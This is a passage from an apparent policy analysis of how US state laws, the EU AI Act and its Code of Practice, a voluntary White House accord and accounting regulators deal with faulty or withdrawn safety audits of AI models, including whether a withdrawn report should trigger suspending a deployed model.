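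Suppose a developer announces in March that an auditor found it compliant, and in June the auditor admits that the audit was faulty. The March announcement was probably lawful, because the developer had reason to believe it. If the developer repeats the claim in July, it will struggle to argue that doing so was reasonable. The Act does not settle whether the developer breaks the rule by leaving the March announcement on its website.

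The Act doesn't require anyone to correct or withdraw an audit report. The nearest rule concerns a disclosure statement in which a large developer lists its owners, addresses and contacts. A developer that submits false information in it can owe $1,000 for every day it fails to correct the error. Illinois has no equivalent fine for failing to correct an audit report, even one that the developer's own auditor has disowned. A developer that learns more after reporting a safety incident "may file an amended report", but it doesn't have to.

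Officials also have no set procedure for warning the public. Starting in 2029, the state's emergency management agency must send lawmakers and the governor an annual report, which can include anything the agency considers relevant to frontier model safety. The agency could mention a discredited audit there, but the warning might come almost a year late.

Officials may first hear about a bad audit from someone who worked on it. The Act amends the state's whistleblower law to bar any employer from retaliating against an employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the Act. This wording appears to protect the auditor's staff as well as the developer's.

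### California

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. One of them, *AB 1405* (enacted text, CalMatters, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of how well a model answers virology questions probably falls outside this definition, so the law would not apply to many of the rapid evaluations that developers now use.

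For covered audits, the law requires some of what belongs in a good evidence file. The auditor's report must describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. The auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit followed the law, and must keep the documents that support the results for at least ten years.

Any member of the public will be able to report a registered auditor's misconduct. The agency may investigate and obtain the information reasonably necessary to decide whether the auditor broke the law, which presumably includes working papers. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removing the auditor, it must give them written notice and a reasonable opportunity to correct the violation or contest the removal. Complaints about licensed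 accountants go to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own rules and reports its findings to the agency.

An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report, according to a legislative analysis, *AB 1405*. The enacted text omits this ban but requires independent, objective and impartial judgment in reporting conclusions, so a deliberate lie would almost certainly still be a violation. However, the agency would have had an easier case under the earlier wording.

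The law doesn't require an auditor to correct or withdraw a faulty report. Auditors must update their registration details within 90 days of a material change, but they have no deadline for telling anyone that a conclusion was wrong. They are required to give the report only to the company they audited, so if the agency removes an auditor, other readers might never learn which reports to distrust. The agency could partly fix this without a new law. It could accept a prompt public correction as one way for an auditor to remedy a faulty report, and use its existing power to write regulations that specify what a correction must contain.

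The other law creates a higher status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. By 1 January 2028 the same agency must write procedures for deciding whether to suspend or end an organisation's status, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The procedures must account for material misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, inadequate records, failures to follow appropriate standards, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity or competence.

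Lawmakers narrowed this law before passing it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the June version would have created a state commission to write AI safety standards. It also called for procedures to suspend any registered AI auditor, and for checks on whether verification organisations could judge when a system needed periodic reassessment. The enacted law omits that last requirement, which would have helped with expired reports.

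SB 813 doesn't require developers to have an audit. Its main practical effect on developers may be in court. If someone claims that an AI system harmed them, an audit against a standard identified under the law will be relevant but not conclusive. A developer whose audit report is withdrawn would therefore lose part of its defence, which gives it a reason to choose a careful auditor but also to resist a withdrawal.

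The agency still has time to decide what a suspension means for an organisation's existing reports. When the SEC stopped BF Borgers from practising, it told the firm's clients on the same day what to do about past and future filings. California's procedures could require each suspension notice to list the affected reports and state whether customers may still use them. The agency could also make a written recall procedure a condition of the higher status. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If more laws start to require audits, setting these rules beforehand will be easier than adding them later.

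### The European Union

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2026. Its AI Office can evaluate a model when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate systemic risks, which are broadly risks of large-scale harm in the EU. Article 92 of the Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. If an official doubts an evaluator's report, the Commission can therefore run its own test without having to persuade the evaluator or the developer to repeat theirs.

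The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out detailed rules and entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under these rules, the Commission can ask for model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer turn off logs that would record the Commission's testing. Few outside evaluators have negotiated access like this.

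Finding experts to use this access may be harder. In judging whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The most experienced evaluators usually have such contracts. The Commission can dismiss an expert it has appointed if serious doubts arise about the expert's independence or if the expert fails to protect secrets. The regulation doesn't give the Commission a similar power over an evaluator that the developer hired.

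Under the regulation, the Commission can reopen a case it closed without fining the developer if it based that decision on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A safety report that its author later withdrew could count as such information. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, which is ample time even if a fault takes as long to emerge as it did in the Marine Corps audit. Reopening the case lets the Commission reconsider whether to punish the developer, but there is no approval to reconsider, because the EU does not approve general-purpose models before release.

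An oversight body can still act against the model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. In an urgent case, it can order temporary measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the Act. A withdrawn report would not normally be enough for such an order, because a report can be withdrawn even if the developer has broken no rule.

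EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Illinois maximum of $3 million per violation would hardly affect that company's decisions, although bad publicity might.

### The EU's Code of Practice

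Developers can show how they meet the AI Act's duties by signing a voluntary code. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories of its safety chapter to give the AI Office a report on each covered model, explaining why they consider the model's systemic risks acceptable. They must submit this report without redactions, except those that national security law requires.

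The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples are a weak check. If an automatic scorer is wrong 10% of the time, five samples have only a 41% chance of including a mistake (1 − 0.9^5), while 30 samples have a 96% chance. The AI Office should therefore routinely ask for more when a conclusion depends on an automatic scorer.

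The Code also gives at least 20 business days as an example of suitable testing time for most systemic risks and methods, five times as long as SecureBio had with Astra. Since this is an example and not a minimum, a developer could argue that a particular test needed less time, but it would have to make that case to a regulator.

In addition to their own staff, signatories must use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody suitable. A signatory whose search fails must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception for failed searches is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a signatory could exploit it by offering terms that good evaluators would refuse.

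The developer's report to the AI Office includes any available reports by these evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators must be able to control how their findings are published. The Code has no rule on how they should correct those findings, but it requires the developer to respond if the developer's own reasoning no longer holds.

At the start, the developer must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. If one of them occurs, or if new developments seriously undermine an evaluation, the developer must update its report. An evaluator's withdrawal would usually require an update if the developer had relied heavily on the evaluator's work. Each update needs a new version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The developer must also normally update reports on its most capable models at least every six months,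 even if nobody has found a fault.

The deadlines for these duties are fairly loose. The developer should finish an update within "a reasonable amount of time" of learning about the problem, and then has five business days to send it to the AI Office. A developer acting in good faith can sometimes take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report. If the developer's own change to a model requires an update, the developer must finish the update before releasing the new version.

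One withdrawal can affect several models. Suppose a developer skips part of the testing for model B because B is no more dangerous than model A. If new evidence then shows that A's risks may not be acceptable, the developer has six months to find another suitable comparison or run the skipped tests on B. By then B might be out of date, so a limit of a month or two would be more useful.

### The White House Accord

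In the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, six AI companies promised to use outside auditors or evaluators. The accord gives no federal body a legal right to see an auditor's papers, order a second audit or reopen a release decision. A company that dismissed its auditor without replacing it would not violate federal law, even though it had broken its promise.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices in general, so a company that advertised an audit it never had could face serious consequences. This authority would be less useful if the company had honestly relied on a report that turned out to be wrong.

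The accord is also unlikely to replace state rules. Illinois will let a developer comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document only if it requires independent audits and sets incident-reporting standards substantially equivalent to the state's own. A voluntary promise would not qualify. For the auditor commitment to be useful to people who rely on the reports, the companies and the government would at least have to settle who receives each report, who can challenge it and who must be told if it is withdrawn.

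### How others inspect auditors

An oversight body that waits for complaints will miss faults that nobody outside the evaluator can see. Accounting regulators therefore inspect auditors routinely. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects annually the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors read the working papers for the audits they select. The board can fine firms and individuals and bar them from auditing public companies.

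PCAOB inspection reports are less useful as warnings. They describe deficient audits but do not name the audited companies, so investors cannot tell which audit opinions to distrust. Criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. The PCAOB also relies on the SEC to decide what companies must do about their filings.

US government auditors undergo peer review under the Yellow Book. At least once every three years, outside reviewers examine an audit organisation's quality controls and a selection of its audits, then rate it pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. The reviewers cannot punish anyone, but an organisation that audits others must publish its latest review, and a failure would be hard to explain to clients.

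| Regime | Report and papers | More work | Public warning | Discipline for the auditor | Reopening the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Redacted report; no express right to papers | Only by arguing that the audit did not meet the law | No set procedure | None in the Act | No release approval to reopen |
| California | Information needed to investigate misconduct | No express power | No set procedure | Removal from the register or loss of higher status | No |
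| EU | Unredacted developer reports from signatories | The Commission can test the model itself | No set procedure for evaluators' reports | Dismissal of its own experts only | It can reopen closed cases and act against the model |
| PCAOB and SEC | Yes | Yes, including new audits | Yes, but inspection reports omit company names | Fines and bans | The SEC can require new audits for future filings |
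| Yellow Book peer review | Reviewers read selected files | Recommendations only | Published rating of the organisation | No | No |

Peer review would be the quickest system for AI evaluators to copy, because it needs no new law and the evaluators already have the necessary skills. But the field is so small that reviewers would often judge friends or competitors. Three years between reviews is also too long when a new AI model may come out every few months. An annual review would be more realistic, with an extra one after an evaluator makes a major change to its software.

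Reviewers would also need to read enough reports. If an evaluator publishes 30 reports in a year and three have serious faults, a reviewer who reads five at random has a 43% chance of seeing at least one faulty report. Reading ten raises this to 72%. Reviewers can improve these odds by choosing the reports that had the shortest deadlines or that people relied on most, but they could not then treat the share of faulty reports they found as typical of the evaluator's reports.

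The PCAOB's practice of leaving out company names would not suit AI. AI has so few large developers that readers could often guess the name from the date and the type of model. More importantly, customers need to know which report to stop using. Reviewers could leave employees' names and trade secrets out of the published version, but they should name the report.

### Should a withdrawn report suspend a deployment?

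Even a body with all five powers would have to decide what happens to a model already in use. Lawmakers could instead require developers to suspend a model whenever an evaluator withdraws a safety report on it.

The argument for an automatic rule is that if evidence of safety was necessary for the launch, it should also be necessary for keeping the model on sale. Otherwise a developer could obtain a favourable report, launch the model and lose nothing when the report was found inadequate. An automatic rule would also be fast and leave little room for lobbying. Developers would have a strong reason to pay for better audits, and to have two evaluators test the most important claims in case one report failed. European authorities took a similar approach to most of the medicines that depended on Synapse's studies.

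Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar proposal in a June 2026 essay, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. He compared AI models to aircraft and argued that a model's release should be "blocked or reversed" if it does not meet high safety standards. Unlike failing a safety standard, however, losing a report may not be evidence of danger.

Whether a withdrawal justifies a suspension depends on how much the report mattered. In the earlier example, a clean report lowered the probability of a serious fault from 5% to 2.1%. If the evaluator withdraws the report because the tests did not work, the probability goes back to about 5%. Suspension is worthwhile when this probability is higher than the cost of suspension divided by the harm it would prevent:

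- If that ratio is 3%, the report was what justified the deployment, and the developer should suspend the model.
- If it is 10%, the developer could have launched without the report, so the withdrawal does not justify a suspension.
- If it is 1%, the developer should not have launched the model even with the report.

An automatic rule would therefore suspend some models unnecessarily. This could do serious harm if, for example, a hospital used the model to schedule urgent appointments. But if the evaluator withdrew the report because it had found real failures, the probability of a fault could be far above 5%, and continued use might not be justified even under the 10% threshold.

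The more serious objection is that evaluators would withdraw fewer reports if they feared causing a shutdown. Suppose 20 reports are faulty and two of them cover dangerous models. Under an automatic rule, evaluators might withdraw only half of the 20, which would on average stop one dangerous model and nine sound ones. If a withdrawal led only to a review, they might withdraw 90%. Reviewers who recognised 60% of the dangerous models they reviewed would then stop 1.08 of them on average, about as many as under the automatic rule, and far fewer sound ones.

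These figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If evaluators withdrew 90% of faulty reports under either rule, the automatic rule would stop 1.8 dangerous models and clearly be safer, though it would also suspend about 16 sound ones. Nobody has measured how much the threat of a shutdown would discourage AI evaluators from withdrawing faulty reports, but they already depend on developers for access, so the effect is unlikely to be small.

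An automatic rule would also give companies a reason to attack good reports. A company that got the report on a competitor's product withdrawn, even briefly, could take that product off the market. Evaluators would have to investigate every complaint more cautiously, and warnings would take longer to reach the public.

A better rule would have automatic deadlines but not automatic suspension. Before launch, the developer would give the oversight body a list of the reports its decision depended on. If an evaluator withdrew one of them, the response would depend on what other evidence remained:

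| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The report was the only good evidence against a catastrophic harm, or the evaluator has found that its conclusion on such a harm was false | Restrict the dangerous function immediately |
| The possible harm is less severe, and no other good evidence covers it | Add monitoring and supply new evidence within ten business days, or restrict the function |
| Sound evidence from another source covers the same risk | Keep the model running and publish the reasoning |

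The evaluator would decide only whether the report was still valid, and the oversight body would decide whether the developer's remaining evidence was good enough. The evaluator would face less pressure because it would not be directly responsible for a shutdown, although everyone would still know that its decision had started the process.

A restriction can also be narrower than removing the whole model. The developer could block answers about dangerous biology, stop an agent from sending email, or return customers to an earlier version whose report is still valid. Before going back to an earlier version, the developer should check that this would not bring back a fault the newer one fixed.

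The EU could introduce much of this through the existing Code. Developers already have to list the conditions under which their safety justification would fail, and they could add the withdrawal of any important outside report to that list. The AI Office would then need to replace "a reasonable amount of time" with a fixed deadline. Illinois and California would probably need new legislation, because neither state's audit law lets officials restrict a model when its safety report fails.

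### Models that nobody can recall

No suspension rule works well for a model whose weights are public, because the developer cannot delete the copies people already have. Anyone who wanted to misuse the model could ignore an order to stop using it, so the order would mostly burden law-abiding companies.

Developers need stronger evidence before releasing a model's weights than before hosting it on their own servers. Suppose an evaluator discovers a serious fault three months after launch. The developer of a hosted model can end the exposure then, but if people keep using downloaded copies for two years, the exposure lasts eight times as long. If expected harm is proportional to the length of exposure, the developer should tolerate only about an eighth of the probability of a fault. A limit of 3% for the hosted model would become about 0.4% for the downloadable one.

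One practical option is for the developer to host the model for several months before releasing its weights, which gives evaluators time to find mistakes in their reports while the developer can still act on them. This delays the benefits of open release, including close study of the model by independent researchers. The delay is easier to justify for a model near a dangerous threshold than for one well below it.

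Public weights make a failed report easier to replace. The tested version remains available even if the developer deletes its copy, so another evaluator can repeat the work without permission. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can also stop using it as soon as it learns that the safety report has failed, but the warning has to reach the hospital, which must then decide for itself.
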